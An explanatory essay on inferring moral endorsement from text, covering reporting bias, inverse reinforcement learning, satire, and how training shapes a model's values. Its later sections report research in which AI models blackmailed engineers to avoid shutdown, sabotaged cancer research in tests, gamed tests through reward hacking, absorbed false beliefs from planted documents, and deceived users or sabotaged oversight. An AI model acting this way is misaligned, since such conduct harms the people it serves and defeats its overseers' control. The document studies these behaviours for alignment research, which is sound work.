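Reporting bias affects which topics people write about and which side of an argument writes more. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how large an error the second effect can cause in estimates of support.

In a town of 1,000 people, 900 condemn a certain practice and 100 approve of it. Those who condemn it think the matter is obvious and write an average of 0.1 statements each. Those who approve feel they have a case to make and write an average of 5 each. The town's corpus then contains 90 condemnations and 500 approvals. Even if every statement is sincere and the program attributes each one correctly, about 85% of the statements express approval of a practice that only 10% of the townspeople approve of.

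Let *p* be the true share of people who approve, *s* the share of statements that approve, *a* the average number of statements per approver and *c* the average number per condemner. Then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*a* / *c*)

In the town, the odds of approval among people are 100 to 900, or about 0.11. Approvers write 50 times as much as condemners, so the odds among statements are about 5.6, which is 500 to 90. To recover the true odds, the researcher would divide 5.6 by 50. But the corpus gives her only the 5.6. She has one equation with two unknowns, *p* and the ratio *a*/*c*, and very different towns would produce exactly the same corpus:

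| People who approve | Statements by each | People who condemn | Statements by each | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 900 | 0.1 | 500 approvals, 90 condemnations |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.18 | 500 approvals, 90 condemnations |
| 900 | 0.56 | 100 | 0.9 | 500 approvals, 90 condemnations |

Collecting more text does not help. If the first town keeps writing at the same rates for ten times as long, the researcher will have 5,000 approvals and 900 condemnations, and she will be more confident in the same wrong answer.

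Counting writers instead of statements helps a little, provided the writers sign their names. Suppose each of the 90 condemnations comes from a different person. The researcher would then count 100 approvers and 90 condemners, and estimate support at 53%. That is closer to the true figure of 10% than the earlier estimate of 85%, but any count of writers misses the other 810 people who condemn the practice, because they never wrote anything. She would do much better to ask 100 residents chosen at random. If they answered honestly, her estimate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true figure.

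### How unequal writing is in practice

Real groups can differ roughly fiftyfold in how much they write. *A small group of prolific users* (Hughes, 2019) describes a Pew Research Center study of tweets that American adults posted between June 2018 and June 2019. Among those with public accounts, 6% wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics, and the median user wrote none. On average, a member of that 6% wrote about 42 times as many political tweets as a member of the other 94%.

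News comments show a similar, less extreme pattern. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments posted by 6.2 million users of the South Korean site Naver News from 2008 to 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50% of the comments and the least active half wrote 15%, so the most active group wrote about 17 times as many comments per person. These figures exclude readers who never commented. Politics was the most unequal of the six news categories, and the inequality rose sharply during presidential elections.

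These ratios compare people who write a lot with people who write little, whereas *a*/*c* compares people who hold opposite views. Heavy writers bias the count only if their mix of views differs from everyone else's, and the evidence suggests that it does. In the Pew data, 55% of the prolific political tweeters described themselves as very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of users who did not tweet about politics.

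The writing rates of opposing camps can also change quickly. In *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, Törnberg (2025) used two national election surveys that asked Americans how they had voted and how often they posted about politics. When he weighted Twitter users by how much they posted, Democratic voters outnumbered Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024, when Twitter had become X, Republicans had a modest majority on the same measure, a swing of about 50 points. Without this weighting, users had also moved towards the Republicans but still leaned slightly Democratic. The surveys measured votes rather than moral views, and the posting rates are self-reported. Still, a correction for posting rates that was right for 2020 would have increased the error if a researcher had applied it to posts from 2024.

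Unlike in the invented town, the bias can also work against the minority, because people who think they are outnumbered may keep quiet. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey of users of political forums on Reddit, found that such people were more willing to post if they thought the forum had a diverse membership, and less willing if they thought its moderators removed many posts. This means the same person may write freely in one forum and say nothing in another. The Max Planck Society's *Online discussions* describes a four-week experiment with 520 people on Reddit. Those who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, but among people who did comment, the same impression was associated with writing more.

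Human readers also make the counting mistake. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked Americans what share of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments. Across three studies, the average guess was about 41%. The true figure was 3.1%, but those accounts had written a third of everything on the site. In the first study, people guessed the accounts' share of the content almost correctly, at 38%, so they seem to have noticed how much these users wrote and assumed there were many of them. The size of the error depends on the definition of toxicity. Under the loosest definition the researchers tried, 33% of accounts had posted something toxic.

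All of this evidence comes from social media and comment sections. Books and newspapers have even fewer authors, and editors choose which ones to publish, so there is no reason to expect counts from these sources to be more representative.

### Evidence in what writers take for granted

Gordon and Van Durme saw no complete solution, but they suggested looking for unstated knowledge in sentences about something else. "Both my legs hurt" shows that the speaker expects people to have two legs, though nobody would bother to say so. This expectation is a *presupposition*, a belief that the speaker takes for granted and expects the listener to share.

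Moral beliefs turn up in the same way. Someone who writes "He has forgiven her for reading his diary" assumes that reading the diary was wrong. Researchers could use a program to collect such sentences and find norms that hardly anyone states outright, which would fix part of the problem with the office stairs. But they could not learn from these sentences how many people accept the norm. A gossip columnist who writes that an actress has "admitted" to a divorce treats divorce as shameful, though most of her readers may disagree. The sample would also still include only people who write.

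Statements of disappointed expectations offer similar clues. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Shwartz and Choi used this pattern to try to help models choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, but it usually made them less accurate. XLNet's smaller version, for example, fell from 55% to 49%. The models tended to ignore the "not", so they accepted sentences such as one saying that a cook ran out of onions but his eyes didn't water. Newer models may well handle this better.

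Moral uses of the pattern have a further difficulty, because the surprise that "but" marks may concern either what people do or what they ought to do. "He found a wallet but kept the money" suggests that he should have returned it. "The developer offered the clerk a bribe, but she refused" suggests that clerks often take bribes, not that they should. A better model would not entirely remove this difficulty.

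### Keeping "common" and "permissible" apart

Olson and Forbus's two-slot records, called norm frames, address this confusion. A program using them could file the bribery sentence under "common" without concluding that bribery is acceptable. In a test, their program learned from 100 simple sentences, half of each type, and answered all 94 questions about them correctly. It wrongly found a norm in only 4 of 135 other sentences, which included plain reports such as "Karli yelled in the library".

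The frames do not solve the problem of unequal writing, because the program gives every statement the same weight. It assigns 0.9 to the statement's verdict, leaves 0.1 uncommitted, and merges the weights using a standard rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. In one of Olson and Forbus's examples, the program receives five opinions about eating on the bus. Two are that it is optional, two that it is impermissible and one that it is obligatory. The program ends up with a belief of about 0.48 in "optional" and the same in "impermissible".

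Suppose one of the friends who said "Do not eat on the bus" says it again. By the same rule, the program's belief in "impermissible" rises to just over 0.90, which is enough for it to accept the norm. Each extra statement on one side multiplies the odds by about ten, whoever makes it. If the program read the 590 statements from the invented town, the odds in favour of the practice being permissible would be about 10<sup>410</sup> to 1.

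The program would fail on a corpus, but this is not a criticism of Olson and Forbus, who designed it for people who teach it norms deliberately. They also store who made each statement, so a later version could discount repetition. But the frame has no slot for the number of people who accept a norm, and the slot for how common a behaviour is depends on what people choose to report. Olson and Forbus add that the program cannot criticise the norms it learns, so it would learn a prejudice as readily as a rule about eating on buses.

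### Asking people

The most direct remedy is to ask people for what they would otherwise leave out. Kamath and colleagues had people write captions for 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from an older, widely used dataset, 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation, compared with 52 when the instructions asked for negations. Asking for longer captions did not have this effect, and asking for one kind of information did not elicit other kinds.

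A survey of moral views can estimate *p* directly, or supply the writing rates that a corpus lacks, as the election surveys did for Törnberg. If it samples people at random, it also reaches those who never post. But people answer only the questions they are asked, and a researcher may not think to ask about a norm that she has never seen anyone state. For general knowledge, Gordon and Van Durme suggested having a program collect candidate claims from text and then having people rate how common each one is. For moral claims, the raters would say whether they accept each one. The researcher would still have to decide what to do when they disagree, and the raters' answers would come from outside the corpus.

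## Can endorsement be inferred without assumptions about writers?

In the invented town of 1,000 people, every writer was sincere and the researcher knew it. With a real corpus, she has to judge sincerity from the same text she is using to learn what people value, which she cannot do without first assuming something about the writers. The main argument for this comes from a result about behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

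### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann work in *inverse reinforcement learning*, a field whose researchers try to infer what someone wants from what she does. They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- Her *policy*, π, lists what she does in every situation she could face.
- Her *reward*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, with higher numbers for what she values more.
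- Her *planner*, *p*, turns a reward into a policy, and contains all her skill, reasoning and biases.

A planner *p* and a reward *R* together explain her policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer sees only the policy and wants to know the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would not help.

Suppose Nora hands in lost wallets when people are watching and keeps them when she is alone. At least five pairs explain this.

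| Planner | Reward | What Nora is like |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | She values money and a reputation for honesty. | She gets what she wants. |
| Rational when watched, weak-willed when alone | She values honesty. | She fails by her own standards when alone. |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does. |
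| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she values least. |
| Produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She has no goals. |

A friend of Nora's would consider only the first two rows and might find it hard to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann call the kinds of pair in the last three rows *degenerate*. They can construct such pairs for any behaviour without knowing anything about the person.

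Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy satisfies the theorem. Nora's conduct is therefore compatible with her valuing honesty, cruelty or anything else.

This matters to anyone building a machine to help Nora. The machine's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best it could have done, measured by Nora's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, there is some reward, not ruled out by Nora's behaviour, under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

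Behaviour can be ambiguous even when the observer knows the person is rational. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists deal with this. Watching the same person in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different consequences can identify her reward up to a constant, but only if the observer knows how she turns rewards into actions. Economists can also assume the reward and infer something else. For example, one team assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and inferred what they believe about their own serves.

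Any assumption about the planner, the process by which preferences lead to behaviour, will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of this process would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. Most methods instead assume that people choose well, with some random error. But real mistakes often follow a pattern, and an observer who overlooks the pattern will take a repeated mistake for a preference.

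### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The degenerate pairs look contrived, so an observer might try to exclude them with Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Their argument has three steps.

1. A program that describes any pair that fits the behaviour can also produce the behaviour with a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward.
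2. Another short addition turns the behaviour into a degenerate pair. The pair with no goals, for example, needs only the behaviour and a reward of zero.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits:

*K*(degenerate pair) ≤ *K*(simplest pair) + *c*

Here *c* is a limit on the length of the additions. The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which *c* is small. A contrived language could abbreviate the sensible pair to the single symbol "0" and make all the others extremely long.

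A similar proof covers opposite values. If a pair of reward and planner fits someone's behaviour, it still fits when both the reward and the planner's response to it are reversed, because the two reversals cancel out. The reversals add very little to the program, so the new pair is about as simple as the original. For example, if Nora's behaviour fits a love of honesty and a weak will, it also fits a hatred of honesty and a planner that responds to her wishes in reverse.

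The same behavior can fit opposite values without such a strange planner. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the stronger hand. She calls in both cases, although her rewards are exact opposites.

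These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to being the simplest, but not that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's values and biases, is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but label this a conjecture. One of their reasons is the complexity of human bias. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to give the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that after thousands of years nobody has found a simple way to separate values from mistakes.

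This argument has a gap. Human behaviour is also very complex, and the shortest program that produces it might work by describing the person's real values and biases. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that description plus a little more, so the sensible pair would be the simplest. The argument might also count against using simplicity as a guide in physics, where it seems to work well, since a physicist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the sensible pair contains extra information, because it specifies which actions are mistakes. But this makes the pair more complex only if no short program can work out the mistakes from the behaviour, and their evidence for that is mainly that nobody has written such a program.

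The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproven. Even if it is false, the problem of opposite values remains. The sensible pair and its reverse differ only slightly in complexity, and which is simpler may depend on the programming language. An observer who relied on simplicity alone would have to decide whether Nora loves or hates honesty from that slight difference.

### Applying the argument to text

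Armstrong and Mindermann proved nothing about texts, so what follows is an analogy and not part of their theorem. Let *v* be the values a writer endorses and *h* her habit of expression, which determines what she writes given those values. She may write sincerely, ironically, in the role of a character, or as a reporter of other people's opinions. The text *t* is the result:

*h*(*v*) = *t*

The reader has *t* and wants *v*. As with planners, some habit of expression will connect any values to any text.

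The narrator of Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729) laments the poverty of Irish families and suggests that they sell their children as food to the rich. He calculates the profits and discusses how to prepare the meat. At least three kinds of writer could have written exactly these words.

| Writer | Endorsed values | Habit of expression |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere cannibal | He approves of eating poor children. | He writes what he thinks. |
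| Satirist | He is appalled by how the rich treat the poor. | He adopts the voice of someone worse than his targets. |
| Indifferent stylist | He has no view on the matter. | He writes whatever makes a striking pamphlet. |

These writers loosely resemble Nora's degenerate pairs. The satirist habitually writes the opposite of what he values, while what the stylist habitually writes doesn't depend on his values at all. A closer reading of the pamphlet cannot rule out any of the three writers, because each would have written exactly the same text.

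Simplicity does not clearly favour reading Swift as a satirist either, because the sincere reading takes his words at face value and is arguably the simplest. Readers reject it mainly because they assume that hardly anyone approves of eating children. This is a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which values are plausible or what counts as a mistake. It works well for Swift because his proposal is so extreme.

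The assumption is less helpful when a satirist imitates a view that many people hold. In 1702 Daniel Defoe anonymously published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, which copied the style of Tory attacks on Protestants outside the Church of England. Some readers took it for a genuine attack. Modern scholars consider it satire, but readers at the time could not dismiss a sincere reading as implausible, because Tories were publishing similar things.

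The analogy is imperfect because the reader of a corpus has a harder task than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. The observer knows what a person would do in every situation, whereas a corpus contains only what people happened to write. Writing is also an action with its own aims, such as earning money or provoking church authorities, and *h* combines all of these.

### People do understand one another

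The obvious objection is that people infer each other's values all the time, and often agree about them. Nora's friends don't believe that she has no goals, and hardly anyone now thinks Swift was in favor of eating children. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and can't have been learned from observation alone.

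*Normative assumptions*, an informal essay, illustrates these assumptions with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, a buyer offers more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, she offers more because the seller has complimented rather than insulted her. In the third, the compliments or insults and her response will be broadcast to the world. The essay classes the first response as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. The change in price could be the same each time, but people don't see each cause as equally reasonable to care about.

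This answer explains why people agree, but agreement does not show that they are right. People also disagree about these judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values.

A more promising version of the objection relies on language models. A corpus contains many remarks about what other people want, believe and really mean, so a model can learn to infer these things as people do. It could learn to classify Swift as a satirist without a programmer stating any normative assumption. But the model has learned how people attribute values to writers, which is a descriptive fact. A researcher who treats the model's answer as the writer's actual values is relying on the assumptions of the people who wrote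 the corpus.

### Writers' comments on sincerity

Text also contains direct evidence about sincerity. People write "I was joking", accuse politicians of hypocrisy and publish essays on Swift's irony. A letter Swift wrote to the poet Alexander Pope in the same year as his pamphlet also fits well with reading the pamphlet as satire. In it, he complained that two thirds of Ireland's revenues left the country and that Ireland was not free to trade with the rest.

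But a letter is also a text, and readers have to assume that Swift was more candid with a friend than with the public. *Normative assumptions* illustrates the general point with somebody who says "I am not racist" and then "I am telling the truth in the previous statement". Anyone who doubts the first statement has no reason to trust the second. If other people label the lies, the researcher still has to trust what the labellers say.

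Suppose that sincere comments are always true and insincere ones always false. Ann writes that Ben is sincere, and Ben writes that Cleo is insincere. Either Ann and Ben are sincere and Cleo is not, or Cleo is sincere and the other two are not. Adding more comments of this kind would not determine which, because swapping "sincere" and "insincere" throughout any solution gives another solution. But a reader with good reason to trust Ann can infer that Ben is sincere and Cleo is not.

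Real comments are more informative than this, because writers also make claims that readers can check. If Ann is right about train times, street names and last year's election, a reader has some reason to trust what she writes about Ben. The reader is still assuming that someone who is accurate about trains is also candid about people. That assumption is usually reasonable, but some people have a motive to mislead about one particular subject. After his arrest for seditious libel and later release, Defoe published several pamphlets explaining what he had meant. He may well have been honest in them, but he had good reason to say he had been joking even if he hadn't.

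### Evidence from outside the text

People also learn each other's values by watching what others do and punish. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this in *NormGym*. They placed a model in a simulated setting, such as a café or shop, with several other characters, all subject to a hidden rule. The 50 rules were arbitrary, such as requiring a zigzag queue or forbidding a particular exit, so that a model could not recall them from its training text. Any character who broke the rule received a red "X" that everyone could see.

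The model had 200 steps to pursue its own goals and work out the rule. The researchers then gave it new tasks in the same place and counted a task as a success only if the model completed all of it without breaking the rule.

| Who was tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, when told the rule | 90.7% |
| People (best performance on each rule) | 88.0% |

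GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a rule it knew, so its main difficulty was discovering the rule. The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because it uses the best performance on each of 25 rules rather than the average.

The models learned most from their own punishments, less from other characters' punishments, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that characters had to stay more than six squares away from members of other social groups. It saw other characters break this supposed rule 173 times without punishment, but gave up the belief only after receiving a red "X" itself. Human participants, by contrast, said they learned mainly by watching others, or by combining this with learning from their own mistakes. Training a small model on related rules raised its success rate on new ones from 0% to 13.7%, but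 the model still learned little from others' behaviour.

Newer models may well do better, so these scores are weak evidence about what future AI can learn from behaviour. The test's design offers a more lasting lesson. Its sanctions can reveal a rule because Li and colleagues made every red "X" public, immediate and correct. In a real café, a customer might get a dirty look for jumping the queue, for wearing the wrong football shirt, or because the person behind him has a headache. An observer must therefore assume something about why people give dirty looks before learning a rule from them.

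Sanctions do not establish endorsement either. The other characters in the test follow scripts and have no moral views. Real people sometimes enforce rules they privately dislike, often because they fear punishment themselves. Conduct and sanctions can still help a reader of text by ruling out some combinations of values and habits. For example, if Swift had bought children after publishing *A Modest Proposal*, it would be hard to defend him as a satirist.

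### Which assumptions are reasonable?

Some of the necessary assumptions are modest enough that almost everyone accepts them. One is that people don't consistently pursue the opposite of what they value, which rules out the reversed planners. Another is that an irrelevant number doesn't change how much someone really values a box of chocolates. For text, the equivalent is Geach's presumption that a writer of nonfiction means a free-standing statement unless something suggests otherwise.

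Modest assumptions can be enough for practical purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route recommendations by 16% to 24% on its measure of quality. The project relied on the assumption that people choose their routes fairly sensibly, which few would dispute.

Other assumptions are much more controversial, such as which to believe when people's words and conduct conflict. An economist who infers preferences from choices may conclude that Nora values money over honesty. A friend who has heard her condemn theft may say that she values honesty but gave in to temptation. People often treat regret like Nora's as a sign of what someone really values. But someone who regrets leaving a strict religious community may be expressing her own values or the ones she was taught as a child, and people from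 different cultures will disagree about which.

The most dangerous assumption is that writers could not sincerely hold views the reader finds monstrous. It helps readers recognise Swift's satire, but a reader who applied it to the newspapers of a slaveholding society would also mistake sincere defences of slavery for satire, and would conclude that the writers shared her opposition to slavery.

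## Does training on a moral view make a model adopt it?

A language model trained on the newspapers of a slaveholding society would learn to write convincing defences of slavery, but it might still condemn slavery when a user asked for its opinion. Here, a model *adopts* a moral view if it expresses the view when answering in its usual character and also acts on it when nobody has brought it up. This definition covers only the model's behaviour and leaves open whether a model can accept a view as a person can.

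Training on text seems mainly to teach a model which views go with which kinds of speaker. Post-training then strongly influences which speaker the model usually sounds like. But training on text can also change how a model behaves by default, and the model's stated opinions do not always reveal the change.

### What next-word training rewards

During base model training, a program measures the model's errors with a number called the *loss*. For a text made up of the words *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on,

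loss = −Σ log *p*(*w*<sub>t</sub> | *w*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *w*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, given all the words before it. A word with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the lower the probability, the more the word adds. (Models predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss.

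The formula contains no term for whether a sentence is true or good, or whether its writer meant it. A villain's line therefore counts as much as a judge's. Suppose that a corpus contains equal numbers of speeches by judges and by villains, and that each speech includes a sentence beginning "Lying is". The judges finish it with "wrong" 90% of the time and "fine" 10% of the time. The villains say "wrong" 20% of the time and "fine" 80% of the time. Three possible models would have these average losses on the last word, using natural logarithms:

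| What the model predicts | Loss on judges | Loss on villains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges' percentages for judges and the villains' for villains | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| The same mixture for everyone (55% "wrong") | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| The judges' percentages for everyone | 0.33 | 1.86 | 1.09 |

The model that predicts every speaker will talk like a judge does worst, because it predicts the villains' words poorly. Training pushes a model towards the first row, where it distinguishes the two kinds of speaker without having to choose between their views.

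If a passage gives no clue about who is speaking, the best prediction is the mixture in the second row. That mixture depends on how many speeches of each kind the corpus contains, so it reflects what people believe no better than the count of statements in the invented town does.

### How post-training favours one character

Post-training often starts with example conversations in which an assistant replies to users. The loss is the same as before, but the replies now all come from one kind of speaker. Developers then usually add *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more probable. If the assistant in these conversations always refuses to lie for users, the model will probably call lying wrong when it speaks as the assistant, though it can still call lying "fine" when it finishes a fictional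 count's speech.

The assistant's character does not always carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model worked as an agent with tools such as email. The researchers think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted on what its original training text had taught it about how AIs behave. That text includes science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly.

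In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This fits the idea that good conduct had become attached to a particular character. But the model still misbehaved often under the name Claude, so the name was only part of the explanation.

### Do models learn more from reliable sources?

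Learning facts can help a model predict text, even though next-word training does not directly reward truth. A model that has learned when Cleopatra lived can better predict thousands of other sentences about Egypt and Rome. A model might therefore predict better if it learns more from an encyclopedia than from an anonymous message board.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in a two-stage experiment with invented sources. They gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote definitions linking each alias to a name. Every definition began with one of two tags. The tags were also random strings, so the model could not have learned a meaning for either one beforehand.

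1. The model trained on definitions and, separately, on questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers. If one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the second tag never fitted. If one linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and saw no questions about them.

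The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model, a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though learning more from definitions with that tag did nothing to reduce its loss in the second stage. The researchers call the difference small but significant, and it held up over 20 repetitions. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. It also grew with model size and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

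In another version, each tag correctly indicated reliability for only 95% of the people. The model then relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers, and it tended to accept the reliable source's occasional mistakes.

In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for names, the model did better on definitions with this tag than on those with the reliable tag, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. The data were also artificial, and the experiment does not show whether models trained on ordinary web text behave the same way.

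In this experiment, a source counted as reliable if it helped to predict other text. That is a reasonable stand-in for truth about Cleopatra, because many independent records agree about her. It works less well for moral views, because a moral claim mostly helps to predict other people's moral opinions. In the newspapers of a slaveholding society, an editorial defending slavery would predict the other editorials better than an abolitionist's pamphlet would. A model that learned to rely on sources that predict other text might therefore rely on the majority of writers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about facts, warning that widespread conspiracy theories and misunderstandings could look consistent enough for a model to treat them as reliable.

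### Do warning labels help?

Stating outright that a training text is false has surprisingly little effect on whether a model comes to believe it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments in which models were trained on documents invented to implant a false belief. Some of the documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice and recognised that the contents were false. Training on the documents still strengthened the false belief, and the notices weakened this effect only for the most outlandish claims.

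This matters for a corpus because a rebuttal also labels the claim it repeats as false, as when someone writes "Here is the lie they tell about refugees" and then repeats the lie. A model may interpret that label correctly in a prompt and still absorb some of the lie in training. However, the experiments tested factual claims rather than moral views, and the documents presented each claim at much greater length than a typical rebuttal would.

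Recognising an unreliable source is easier for models than ignoring it, even when the source is in the prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were told to summarise a topic from one reliable and one unreliable source, and to disregard the unreliable one. It still influenced some of every model's summaries. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which newer systems have since overtaken.

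### Descriptions that change conduct

The documents in those experiments changed a model's statements about the world. Other experiments have tested whether training on descriptions of how AI models behave changes a model's own behavior. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) is a preliminary study of this from Anthropic. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write a working program might rewrite the test so that any program passes.

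The researchers generated two large sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it to copy. The researchers trained base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that offered some temptation to cheat.

| Model | Before the documents | After "Claude often hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
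|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a test series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

A purely descriptive claim about Claude thus made the model behave more like the description. But one of the smaller models did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second.

After training on the well-behaved documents, the model behaved better, but it also picked up the idea of reward as something to pursue. In the largest model, the share of answers whose written reasoning mentioned seeking reward rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after training on the other set. Some of the well-behaved documents had argued that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximise reward.

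Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. The models' rare attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero, and the remaining effects on reward hacking were small. But in another experiment, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, after which they showed very little reward-seeking reasoning, and then trained them in a setting that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward far more than the others. The documents had therefore left a tendency that appeared only after later training.

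Hu and colleagues used 92 to 150 million tokens on this subject alone, a very high concentration. A few hundred science fiction novels scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens may have a much weaker effect.

Kutasov and colleagues used the same technique to improve conduct. They generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19%. The stories were clearly fictional, and none was specifically about blackmail. Many described an AI having an ordinary difficult conversation and gave its reasons for what it did. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

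These stories influenced the model even though they were fictional, presumably because the assistant is an AI and the stories changed the model's expectations of what AIs are like. If so, a novel about a cruel AI may affect an assistant's conduct more than a novel about a cruel human. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure why the stories worked, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

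### Examples and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of teaching good conduct directly. They first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like their tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not do so. Although this was close to training on the test, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

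The researchers then changed the replies so that the AI also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. With roughly three times as much text, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%. A different set of conversations did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the AI never had to resist temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

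The transcripts without ethical reasoning showed only that an AI had declined to do something wrong, which is compatible with many values. An AI that doesn't blackmail an engineer might care about him, expect to be caught, or have missed the opportunity. The advice gave reasons, which ruled out many of these possibilities and also apply to cases that no transcript covers. This explanation is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues say that they do not fully understand why their methods work, and they tested the methods only on Anthropic's models.

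They found that after training on the constitution, the model gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?". It could describe what Claude was supposed to believe, but did not fully answer as Claude when asked about itself. Adding high-quality conversations did not close the gap, and the researchers still found it in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. A test with questions only about Claude's values would have overstated how far the model had adopted them.

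### Stated beliefs and later behaviour

A model can also state a new belief as its own without acting on it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents about capital cities. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game where choosing well depended on the same facts, they made the choice that fitted the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents.

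Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more worrying gap in an experiment about an evaluative belief. Earlier research had shown that models which learn to cheat on programming tasks can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users or sabotaging oversight, which is called *emergent misalignment*. A known remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat but doesn't misbehave elsewhere, probably because cheating with permission is not evidence of a bad character.

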